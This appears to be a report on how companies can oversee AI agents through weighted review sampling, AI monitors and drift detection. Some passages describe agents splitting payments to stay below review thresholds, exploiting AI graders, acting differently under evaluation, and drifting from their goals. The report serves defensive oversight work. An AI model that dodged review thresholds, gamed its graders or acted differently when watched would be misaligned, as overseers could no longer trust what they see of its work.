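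Reversibility affects when to review as well as how often. A reviewer who finds a bad discount rule after a few days can withdraw it and refund people, but a command that deletes a database has to be reviewed before it runs. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, uses an AI evaluator to grade harmful behaviour, with "medium" covering actions that carry some risk but are reversible.

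Software can do much of the sorting from facts it already has, such as which tool the agent used, which files it changed and how much money it moved. These facts indicate how much harm a fault could do, but not how likely a fault is. Novelty and low confidence, which Reid and colleagues also treat as reasons for human review, are mainly signs that a fault is more likely. The expected loss is the chance of a fault multiplied by the harm it would do, so a 1% chance of losing $50,000 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000 both have an expected loss of $500.

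An agent's own confidence is a poor guide to that chance. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy. On a test that combined text and images, all eight models were overconfident on average, one by almost 60 percentage points. A company that reviewed mostly low-confidence work would see too few of the errors its agents made with high confidence.

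### What 300 well-placed reviews can find

Suppose 1,000 of the week's outputs are high-consequence and contain eight of the ten serious faults. The company uses 300 of its reviews on this group and spreads the other 100 across the remaining 99,000 outputs.

Each high-consequence output now has a 30% chance of review. The chance of missing all eight serious faults is 0.7^8, or just under 6%. The sample therefore contains at least one of them in about 94% of weeks, compared with about 4% under uniform sampling. The average number of serious faults in the sample rises from 0.04 a week to 2.4.

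These figures assume that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they catch only 60%, the chance of finding at least one fault falls to about 80%. If they catch 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, it falls to 28%. Better sampling can't make up for very poor reviewing, although 28% is still far higher than the chance with a uniform sample and perfect reviewers.

### When the sorting is wrong

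The gain from reviewing high-consequence outputs more often depends on how well the sorting rule identifies them. Suppose a company's rule marks any change to the login folder as high-consequence, and an agent introduces a security hole by editing a general text-handling file that the login code uses. The rule would class this change as ordinary, so it would not get the extra review.

If all ten serious faults are in the other 99,000 outputs, each has a 100 in 99,000 chance of being reviewed, or about 0.1%. The chance that the sample includes at least one is then about 1%, a quarter of the chance under uniform sampling. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 100 shows only that the fault rate in this group is probably below 3%, so there could still be nearly 3,000 faulty outputs. A manager who saw 400 clean reviews, most of them of the company's riskiest work, could easily conclude that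 the week's outputs had no serious faults.

The company also learns less about ordinary bugs. If 2% of all outputs contain one, the margin of error on the company's estimate of that rate grows from about 1.4 percentage points to 2.7, because the estimate now depends almost entirely on 100 reviews.

### Estimating the total from an uneven sample

Suppose reviewers find two serious faults, both in the high-consequence group. Applying the sample's fault rate of 0.5% (two in 400) to the whole week's work would give 500 faults, which is far too high because the company took most of its sample from the group where faults are common.

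Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard correction in 1952. It divides each finding by its inclusion probability, the chance that the output had of being chosen:

estimated total = sum of 1/π over the faults found

Here π, the inclusion probability, is 0.3 for a high-consequence output, so each fault found in such outputs counts as 1/0.3, or about 3.3 faults. Two such faults give an estimate of 6.7. Auditors use the same calculation. In an example from the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US standard for auditing company accounts, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. Dividing by the sampled fraction, 5%, gives a projected overstatement of $60,000.

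In the thinly sampled group, π is 100/99,000, so one fault found there counts as 990. In 99.8% of weeks, the sample misses both of the faults in that group, and the estimate averages about eight instead of ten. Roughly once in 500 weeks, the sample includes one of them, and the estimate jumps to about 1,000. These rare jumps offset the usual shortfall, so the estimate is right on average.

They also make the estimate very erratic. Its standard deviation is about 45 faults, hardly better than the 50 from a uniform sample. The weighted sample finds 60 times as many serious faults, but the company knows little more about how many there are in total.

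Finding one serious fault in a random 100 outputs is good evidence that the group contains many more than anyone thought, and that the sorting has gone wrong, even though the figure of 990 is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the group's fault rate runs from about 0.025% to 5.4%, or from 25 to 5,400 faults among the 99,000 outputs.

The Hájek estimator, which *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) uses for uneven audits, makes estimates that include large weights vary less but adds a little bias. It divides by the sum of the weights in the sample instead of the known total. This helps when software decides separately whether to select each output, so that the number of reviews varies. It makes no difference here, because 300 weights of 3.3 and 100 weights of 990 already add up to the known total of 100,000. The company would do better to report the groups separately, with an estimate of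 about seven serious faults in high-consequence work and none found in the rest, where the rate could be as high as 3%.

### How many reviews should each group get?

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a sample between groups to make the estimated total as precise as possible. Under Neyman allocation, each group's share of the reviews is proportional to:

N × S

N is the number of outputs in the group and S is the standard deviation of what reviewers measure. If each output is either faulty or sound, S = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's fault rate.

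The high-consequence group has a fault rate of 0.8%, so N × S is about 89. The rest has a rate of only 0.002%, but it is so large that N × S is about 445. Neyman's rule therefore gives the high-consequence group only 67 of the 400 reviews. The rule is meant for estimating the total number of faults, and two faults scattered among 99,000 outputs create more uncertainty about that total than eight among 1,000.

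The company presumably cares more about harm than about the number of faults. To estimate the total loss, it multiplies by the loss from each fault, L, and divides the reviews in proportion to N × S × L. If a fault in the high-consequence group does about 15 times as much damage as one elsewhere, that group gets 300 reviews and the rest of the work gets 100, the same split as above. If it does 100 times as much damage, the split is 381 and 19. Even if those 19 reviews found no faults, the fault rate in the rest of the work could still be as high as about 15%.

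A company that wants only to stop as much harm as possible this week should use all 400 reviews on high-consequence work, where each review has a 0.8% chance of landing on a serious fault, compared with 0.002% elsewhere.

| Reviews of high-consequence work | Reviews of the rest | Chance of including a serious fault | Same chance if all ten are in the rest | Standard deviation of the estimated total |
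|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (uniform) | 396 | 4% | 4% | 50 |
| 67 (best for counting) | 333 | 43% | 3% | 27 |
| 300 | 100 | 94% | 1% | 45 |
| 400 | 0 | 98% | 0% | No estimate possible |

The last 100 reviews raise the chance of finding a fault by only four percentage points. Using them on high-consequence outputs would leave the company knowing nothing about 99% of its output, which seems a bad trade.

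Neyman's rule depends on the fault rates the company is trying to measure, so someone has to estimate them roughly first. *CleanScore* (2026) recommends using pilot data to set the split before the main audit and not adjusting it in response to the audit's results.

Using software's uncertainty to choose which outputs to review can make estimates less accurate if the software is overconfident. Koomullil wanted to know how much of $126.4 billion in grants had a stated research purpose. People had read 651 of the 121,070 distinct descriptions, and Koomullil used those readings to simulate smaller reviews. One scheme chose descriptions in proportion to the money involved. Another followed Neyman's rule, which multiplies the money by the software's uncertainty about each description. With well-calibrated software, 100 reviews under Neyman's rule gave a typical error of $0.16 billion, half that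 of sampling by money alone. In a separate simulation with overconfident software, the error was $2.39 billion under Neyman's rule and $1.31 billion with money alone. Neyman's rule almost never selected the descriptions that the software got wrong with confidence, and gave them enormous weights when it did. An even mixture of the two schemes reduced the error to $1.41 billion.

Uneven sampling often gains little when the goal is only to estimate an overall fault rate. Choi and colleagues grouped one model's answers by its stated confidence and simulated audits with 200 human checks. Giving each group the same number of checks produced a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Dividing the checks in proportion to group size cut this to 2.46, and Neyman's rule only improved it to 2.41, even with perfect knowledge of the error rates. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*,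 calculated the savings from sending people fewer outputs of the kinds that an AI judge rates reliably. The most favourable case saved 12.9% of the human reviews, and a more moderate one barely 2%. The case for consequence-weighted sampling therefore depends on harm being concentrated in a small part of the work.

### How auditors sample money

Auditors have long dealt with populations like this, in which a few payments make up much of the money. Many use monetary unit sampling, which gives every dollar the same chance of selection, so a payment ten times as large is ten times as likely to be checked.

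The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) sets out the method for audits of EU funds. Suppose agents make payments totalling $4 million in a week and reviewers can check 400 of them. Dividing $4 million by 400 gives an interval of $10,000, and reviewers check every payment above it. If there are 100 of these, worth $2.5 million in total, 300 reviews remain for the other $1.5 million, which gives a new interval of $5,000. Software lists the remaining payments in sequence, counts through their dollars from a random starting point and selects the payment that contains each 5,000th dollar. If all the remaining payments are below $5,000, a payment of $1,000 has a 20% chance of selection and one of $50 has a 1% chance.

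Findings are easy to scale up. If a $1,000 payment should have been $500, the error counts as $500/0.2, or $2,500.

The PCAOB's standard is based on similar reasoning but doesn't require this method. Auditors examine in full any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, for example because a mistake in that item alone could exceed the total error they will tolerate. They can sort the rest into groups of similar items, often by value, and every item in those groups must have a chance of being selected.

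The precedent works well for agents that make payments, because each payment has an amount. It works less well for other tasks, such as changing a program, where someone has to guess how much harm a change could do. Even a payment's recorded amount may be wrong. If an agent records a $50,000 transfer as $50, the transfer is very unlikely to be sampled. The PCAOB also warns that auditors can't find missing items by sampling the recorded ones. A company should therefore draw its sample from the bank's records or the software's own log of tool calls, not from the agent's list of what it did.

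### Reviewing only what a monitor flags

Another way to concentrate reviewers' time is to have an AI monitor read everything and send them only the outputs it flags. If the monitor flags 400 of the 100,000 outputs and these include four of the ten serious faults, reviewers will see those four, compared with 2.4 under the 300/100 split.

But they will learn nothing about the other six. The Horvitz-Thompson formula divides by an output's inclusion probability, which is zero for an unflagged output, so the formula cannot account for the ones the monitor missed. The reviewers' records would look the same whether the monitor had missed none, six or 600. The UK's audit regulator, the FRC, accordingly defines audit sampling as a procedure in which every item has a chance of selection. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points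 out that if the way testers collect trajectories never produces a particular situation, collecting more trajectories will not reveal how the agent handles it.

In one simulation by Koomullil, software accepted its own confident classifications without review, and people checked only some of the others. With the looser of two confidence cut-offs, the software classified 98% of the money on its own and got 2.6% of that wrong. The calculation of the total treated those classifications as correct, and its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true total at most 8% of the time. Koomullil suggests also checking a random sample of the classifications the software had accepted.

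A company can do the same with unflagged outputs. Suppose it reviews 300 of the 400 flagged outputs and 100 random unflagged ones. The 100 have only a 0.6% chance of including any of the six missed faults, but they can reveal a monitor that has failed badly. If it were missing 2,000 serious faults a week, the 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one. If the random reviews found no serious faults for a year, the limit would fall to about 57 missed faults a week, assuming the agents and the monitor hadn't changed.

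Random checks can also show that a monitor isn't running. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging, so reviewers received no flagged traffic from those platforms. Checking whether a handful of random transcripts had a filter result would have exposed the failure. These were chats, not agents' work, but the same mistake could happen with an agent monitor.

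Checking the monitor against the cases employees happen to notice is a weaker test. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* discusses OpenAI's report that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. This is weak evidence for the monitor if employees notice only the obvious cases, because both could be missing the same subtle ones.

### Who decides what is high-consequence?

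Engineers can set rules in advance for which outputs to review more often, or the agent can decide as it works. Fixed rules are easy to inspect, but engineers can't anticipate every situation. The agent has more information about the specific task. For example, it may find that an apparently minor file controls the whole payment system. But an agent that has misunderstood the task may also misjudge how dangerous it is.

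Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe a design in which a written specification states where human review is compulsory, where an agent may ask for it and where it isn't needed. Agents can't change the specification. A prototype paused for review at the specified points, but a script approved everything in the trials, so they are evidence that the mechanism runs, not that it catches errors. It seems sensible to let agents raise an output's classification but never lower it.

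People have reasons to misclassify work. A team with a deadline may want its changes in the ordinary group, where they will probably not be reviewed. Managers who fear blame may label too much as high-consequence. If that group grew from 1,000 outputs to 10,000 with the same eight faults and 300 reviews, the chance that the reviews include at least one fault would fall from 94% to about 22%. The company can limit both problems by having someone outside the team set the rules and by capping the size of the high-consequence group.

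### Many small harms or a few large ones

Consequence-weighted sampling can neglect faults that are individually minor but add up. Suppose the eight high-consequence faults cost $10,000 each, or $80,000 in total, while 2,000 ordinary bugs cost $100 each, or $200,000 in total. The ordinary bugs do more damage overall, but most of the reviews go to high-consequence outputs.

This loss is smaller than it seems, because common faults take fewer reviews to find. If 2% of outputs are faulty, 100 reviews will usually include at least one faulty output. The company can then look for a shared cause and fix many of the faults together, so extra reviews of individual outputs would add little.

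Comparing totals in dollars also assumes that the harms are interchangeable, and some are not. A thousand customers who each wait an extra minute don't obviously outweigh one whose medical records become public. The company has to make that judgement when it sets L, the loss from a fault.

Weighting a sample by consequence also limits what it can be used to measure later. Koomullil's sample, which was weighted by dollar value, gave useful estimates of how many dollars the software had misclassified. It was almost useless for controlling the number of misclassified descriptions, because low-value descriptions were very unlikely to be sampled. For the same reason, a sample weighted by money is a poor basis for estimating how many of a company's customers had a bad experience.

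### Rules that agents can learn

If every payment above $10,000 goes to a reviewer, an agent may start splitting a $15,000 payment into two of $7,500. This can happen without any intent to deceive if the agent tries different approaches and keeps those that work, because smaller payments go through faster.

Training can make this much worse. Reid and colleagues warn that training an agent on an AI grader's scores puts pressure on it to exploit the grader's weaknesses. Anthropic modified a monitor in its training environments to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. Anthropic has also noted that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated, so a review the agent can anticipate may not show how it normally works.

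Secret rules would be harder to learn, but employees couldn't follow them and outsiders couldn't judge whether they were any good. The company only needs to keep the random draw secret. It can publish the inclusion probabilities, as long as the software chooses outputs after the agent has finished and doesn't tell the agent which ones it chose.

Random review is better at catching repeated acts than single ones. If each payment has a 1 in 990 chance of review, an agent that splits a payment once will almost certainly escape notice, but one that does it 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of being sampled at least once. An agent can't escape compulsory review by chance, because it has to wait for approval. The company should therefore add up related payments before applying the threshold, and look for unusual numbers of payments just below it.

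### A mixed scheme

The company can combine compulsory review, weighted sampling and a random minimum without exceeding its 400 reviews. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 high-consequence outputs could do severe, irreversible harm. These 100 contain three of the serious faults, and the other 900 contain five.

| Group | Outputs | Reviews | Chance of review | Each fault found counts as | Serious faults | Average number in the sample |
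|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | 100 | 100 | 100% | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Weighted | 900 | 200 | 22% | 4.5 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Random minimum | 99,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 990 | 2 | 0.002 |

Reviewers now see an average of 4.1 serious faults a week, compared with 2.4 when all 1,000 high-consequence outputs had the same chance of being reviewed. They see three of the 4.1 before the output takes effect. If they catch 60% of the faults they see, they would identify about 2.5 a week. An output that an AI monitor flags could move into the weighted group, but outputs without a flag should always stay in the draw.

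Suppose that in one week the reviewers find three faults in the compulsory group, one in the weighted group and none in the random minimum. The estimate for high-consequence work is then 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 serious faults. The rest of the work could still have a fault rate of up to 3%.

The random minimum depends on how large a hidden problem the company will tolerate. Lowering the limit from 3% to 1% requires 300 clean reviews, which the company could collect over three weeks if the agents stayed the same. The EU's audit rules require at least three items from each randomly sampled group, but three clean reviews would be consistent with a fault rate of more than 60%. Koomullil's simulations support keeping some reviews for a broader random draw, but they covered only even mixtures and no scheme with compulsory review. The one-quarter share of reviews used here has no experimental basis.

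Reviewers may also skim the random minimum once they realise it almost never contains anything serious. Mixing all sampled outputs into one queue without group labels makes this harder. Compulsory reviews usually have to stay separate because an agent is waiting for the answer.

A single serious fault in the random minimum is enough to justify searching for other outputs with the same cause, and probably pausing the agents that produced them. If the sorting rule was at fault, that type of work should move to the weighted group from the next draw. The current week's estimate still has to use the old inclusion probabilities, because the software drew the sample with them.

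## How can software detect that an agent's behaviour has changed?

A sample of last month's work is a poor guide to next month's if the agents have changed in between. Engineers call such a change drift. The term also covers changes in the work the agents receive, which matter because an agent that handles familiar requests well may handle new ones badly. Software can easily check every output for drift because it only has to compare numbers from different dates, not judge whether each output is right. Someone still has to find out whether a change is an improvement or a decline.

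### Four sources of drift

| Source of drift | Example | Can software detect it without human labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model or prompt | The provider replaces the model behind the coding agent | Yes, by rerunning fixed tasks |
| Changed inputs | A new mobile app brings login requests the agents rarely saw before | Yes, but not whether the agents handle them well |
| Changed standard of correctness | The security team decides that every login fix must also limit repeated attempts | No |
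| Change within one long run | An agent asked to fix the login page starts redesigning customer accounts | Partly, by comparing later actions with the original request |

"Model or prompt" includes the software around the model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also lists the document retrieval system, the agent's tools, user feedback and the refusal policy.

A change in the standard is the hardest kind of change to detect. In the login example, the requests and the agents' fixes look the same as they did last week, so software that compares the two weeks finds no difference. But a fix that was acceptable last week is now faulty, and only someone who knows the new rule can recognise that.

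### Control charts and cumulative sums

Suppose an AI monitor checks 1,000 outputs a day and normally flags about 20 of them (2%). After a model update, the average rises to 25 a day (2.5%). The daily count already varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so 25 flags in a single day is not unusual.

The simplest detector is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s. A three-sigma chart raises an alarm when the day's count of flags is more than three standard deviations above the baseline, which here means 34 or more. After the update, each day has a 4.8% chance of reaching 34, so the alarm takes about three weeks on average. The chart is slow because it uses only one day's count at a time, so ten slightly bad days in a row don't trigger it.

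A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the small excesses. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954. Each day, software calculates:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − baseline − k)

Here x_t is the day's count, S_{t−1} is the running total from the previous day, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Engineers usually set k to half the rise they want to detect, which is 2.5 flags in this example. The total never falls below zero, so a run of days with few flags can't hide a later rise. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold, h.

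With h = 22, the nine days after the update might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 23 | 27 | 19 | 28 | 26 | 22 | 30 | 25 | 27 |
| S | 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 7 | 10.5 | 10 | 17.5 | 20 | 24.5 |

No day comes near 34 flags, but the total passes 22 on day nine, which is about the average delay for a rise of this size. The CUSUM is faster than the three-sigma chart and also raises fewer false alarms. If nothing changed, it would raise one roughly every 1,000 days, compared with one every 400 days for the three-sigma chart.

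The control chart catches large jumps faster than the CUSUM. If flags doubled to 40 a day, the chart would usually raise an alarm on the first day and the CUSUM on the second. Running both takes almost no extra work.

SAS, a statistics software company, describes choosing k and h by average run length, the average number of samples before an alarm. The run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. In the example, halving h to 11 would cut the delay from nine days to about five, but would cause a false alarm about every 70 days.

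The calculation also shows why drift detection relies on automated flags. If the company used only its 400 human reviews a week, which find about eight ordinary faults, a CUSUM with equally rare false alarms would take about eleven weeks to detect the same rise from 2% to 2.5%.

### Comparing two sets of outputs

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, sets its baseline automatically, whereas control charts and CUSUMs need someone to choose one. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older part and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it reports a change and discards the older part.

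ADWIN's window grows while the agents are steady, which makes the comparison more precise, and shrinks after a change. However, the method is slow. With a month of steady data and a fairly sensitive setting, it would take about three weeks to detect the rise from 2% to 2.5%. It suits a company that doesn't know how large a change to expect.

A two-sample test compares all the outputs from two periods and can find changes that don't affect the average. If an agent starts writing some very short answers and some very long ones, their average length may stay the same. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which *You've Changed* (2025) applies to text from language models, would detect this change. For each possible length, it calculates the share of answers in each period that are shorter, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. If 45% of March's answers and 60% of April's are under 200 words,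 the gap at 200 words is 15 percentage points.

A permutation test can then show whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. Software mixes the two months' outputs, divides them at random into two new sets and measures the difference again. It repeats this thousands of times. If only 1% of the random divisions give a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

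With enough data, such a test can detect even trivial differences. Two sets of 14,000 outputs give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5%. Two sets of 100,000 would usually reveal a rise to 2.2%, which may not be worth investigating. A company should therefore decide how large a change matters before setting the test's sensitivity.

### False alarms that use up reviewers' time

Repeating an ordinary statistical test every day produces many false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on fresh data each day, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this problem with AI judges. A test repeated on a rolling window raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams where nothing had changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

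Li's alternative works like a series of bets. Software starts with an imaginary $1 and, each time new data arrives, bets that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets don't make money on average, so the chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most 1%. Li ran ten such series at once and raised an alarm when any of them reached $100, which kept the total risk of a false alarm below 10% however long the monitoring lasted. The actual false alarm rate was 3%.

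Page–Hinkley, a close relative of the CUSUM, also kept false alarms low in Li's experiment, but it detected a subtle change to the judge in only 8% of runs, compared with 97% for the bets. A CUSUM's performance depends on how well its settings match the change, so this result doesn't mean that it is generally a poor detector.

False alarms also multiply when a company watches many things separately. Fifty control charts that each give a false alarm once in 400 days will together give one every eight days. Reading 50 outputs after each alarm, at ten minutes apiece, takes a full working day.

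But combining everything into one chart can hide problems. Li simulated a mild decline confined to one kind of request. A monitor that pooled all requests never detected it, while separate monitors for each kind often did. A sensible compromise is to chart high-consequence work separately and combine most of the rest.

### Silent changes behind a model's interface

Most companies rent the model behind their agents from a provider, which can change it without telling them. In the best-known early study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The first version of their paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

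Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test didn't show that either could tell primes from other numbers. After the researchers who ran the test added numbers that weren't prime, the gap narrowed, with the March version scoring 84% and the June version 51%. Those researchers had also reported a large fall in the share of code that ran as submitted, but much of the fall came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code.

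The model's behaviour had changed, and the formatting marks could have broken a program that expected plain code. But Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a change in behaviour isn't the same as a loss of ability. The study also didn't measure silent changes, because the two versions were openly different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025).

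Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes that providers hadn't announced. For more than four months, they monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider). Every hour they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in its answer. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared each batch of 24 measurements with the next. They reported a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level.

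They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable. They found no changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, although one said it makes changes regularly.

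Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that only about a quarter of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, reveal these probabilities. They therefore developed a test that needs only the model's answers. It uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words, so even a tiny change to the model can make it favour one. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A provider's public log confirmed that one of these occurred because the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

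Hourly checks of an average endpoint cost about 50 cents a year in the second study. Such checks can detect even a single step of further training, which may make no difference to an agent's work. An alarm is therefore a reason for a company to rerun its own test tasks, but it doesn't show that the company's agents have become worse. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also points out that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the original model.

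### How Claude Code got worse

Few companies have described drift in a deployed agent in detail. One exception is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces a decline in quality in March and April 2026 to three changes in the software around the model.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. On 26 March it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found the agent forgetful and repetitive. The third change was the April instruction to be less wordy.

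Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Its internal tests didn't reproduce the problems. The memory bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. A separate chart for sessions that users resumed after an hour would probably have made the memory bug easier to find.

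The instruction to be less wordy had also gone through weeks of testing with no sign of harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one of these tests showed a 3% drop. Declines of that size are hard to detect. If the success rate fell from 70% to 67%, engineers would need nearly 3,800 independent runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number.

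Anthropic's tests missed a decline in Claude's answers in 2025, when bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers and corrupted other answers. Anthropic said this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that grades only the finished result would show no change if an agent made more errors but recovered from them. The company also had no clear way to connect complaints to its recent changes. It has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. A dated list of every change to the model, prompt and tools would also help, because engineers could check which changes came shortly before an alarm.

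### Inconsistency that looks like drift

An agent can pass a test on Monday and fail it on Tuesday even though nothing has changed, because models choose their words partly at random. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how inconsistent models are on easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The study asked each of 18 models the same 544 questions six times.

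Based on the results, if GPT-6.2 Astra attempted each question four times, it would give both right and wrong answers on an estimated 0.4% of questions, or about two. The estimate is 6.4%, or 35 questions, for Claude Opus 5.5 and 31%, or 169, for the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A single changed answer is therefore much stronger evidence of drift in a model like GPT-6.2 Astra than in one like Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

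When there are many tests, even slight inconsistency in an agent causes frequent false alarms. Suppose a company runs 100 fixed tasks every night, and the agent has a 97% chance of passing each one. On 95% of nights, it will fail at least one task that it passed the night before. An engineer who investigated every new failure would be busy nearly every day, even if the agent's behaviour had not drifted.

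Software can usually detect a change in an agent's behaviour by running each task several times and comparing the results with earlier ones. If an agent passed a task ten times out of ten last month and four out of ten this month, something has probably changed. One failure in ten is weak evidence. Engineers also need to keep the wording of the tasks exactly the same, because rewording a test can change the result even when the model hasn't changed. Kelly and colleagues wrote four similar versions of each question, and when one of the 12 best models failed any of the four, it usually failed only one.

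Each of these questions needed a single answer and no tools. An agent makes many choices in a run, so its results may well vary more.

### Change within one long run

An agent can also drift away from its instructions during a single task, which researchers call goal drift. Rauno Arike and colleagues measured it in runs of more than 100,000 tokens in their *Technical Report* (2025). All the agents they tested tended to drift more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and messages pushed them towards another goal.

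More recent models resist this kind of pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions told them to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged them to reduce emissions instead. The researchers measured drift as:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total budget

"Aligned" is the money in investments that serve the original goal, and "misaligned" is the money in investments that serve the other goal. An agent with 80% of its budget in profitable stocks and 20% in low-emission ones would score 0.2. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at almost zero over 30 steps.

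But many of these models drifted when they took over a run that GPT-4o-mini had started. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. The experiment used ten runs per model, and newer models may do better, but it suggests that companies should check an agent's direction when one model hands unfinished work to another, for example when a cheap model starts a task and a stronger one completes it.

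Some agents identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. In a related test, several put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. An AI monitor that reads only what an agent writes about its goal could miss this. The researchers found the drift by measuring where the money was. In the login example, software could similarly compare the files the agent has changed with the original request every hour, and alert someone when the agent starts editing unrelated parts of the program.

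### Changes that a moving baseline hides

Regularly updating the baseline reduces alarms from harmless changes, such as agents learning about a new product, but it can also hide a slow decline. Suppose the flag rate rises from 2% to 3% over 200 days, or 0.005 percentage points a day. A baseline made from the previous 30 days is only about two weeks behind, so each day's count is, on average, less than one flag above it. A three-sigma chart needs about 13 extra flags to raise an alarm, so it would probably miss the trend. A CUSUM that still used the original 2% baseline would probably raise an alarm within three months.

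Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, demonstrated this trade-off in a simulation of five agents that answered one another's questions. Some of the correct answers changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. A chart with a fixed baseline raised repeated alarms about this legitimate learning, while one with a moving baseline set from the previous 200 steps largely avoided them.

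The researchers then had one agent begin giving useless answers. When it reached its full rate of bad answers within 10 steps, the moving chart clearly showed the change. When it took 800 steps, the agent mostly went undetected, and the other agents' accuracy slowly declined. Helm and colleagues suspect that every monitor faces this trade-off, although they haven't proved it.

A company can reduce the problem by keeping both a moving baseline to catch sudden changes and a fixed baseline from a period that people have reviewed carefully. The fixed baseline will trigger some alarms about harmless changes. Someone should investigate these alarms before resetting the baseline, because a reset makes the agent's current behaviour the new standard for comparison.

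Neither baseline can reveal a fault that has been there from the start. For example, if an agent has always forgotten to check for a missing password field, its behaviour hasn't changed. In Kelly and colleagues' results, about half of the models' shortfall in reliability came from questions they got wrong all six times, which a drift detector would never have flagged.

### When the AI judge changes

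Companies often use an AI judge to score their agents' work, and the judge can drift too. If its scores fall, either the agents have become worse or the judge has become stricter.

A new version of an AI judge can score the same work very differently. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. Every change of version made the marking stricter or more lenient, in one case by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A teacher who changed judges between two terms could have mistaken the change in marking for a large decline in students' writing. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), updating one Mistral model replaced 59% of the proposals that the judge had ranked in the top 30%. The new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score, which made it almost useless for choosing between them.

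A newer judge isn't necessarily better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found no reliable improvement from one release to the next in a series of MiniMax models.

A judge that stays the same can still become unreliable if the cases or the company's policies change. *PromptOps* (2026) describes this as a loss of agreement between the judge and the standard people want it to apply. Engineers can revise the judge's prompt, but the revision may make its verdicts worse on cases it used to handle well, so they also need to retest it on the old cases.

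A company can detect changes in a judge by having it regularly rescore a fixed set of outputs that people have already scored. The outputs and the human scores stay the same, so a lasting shift in the judge's scores means the judge has changed. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest change would have taken about 100.

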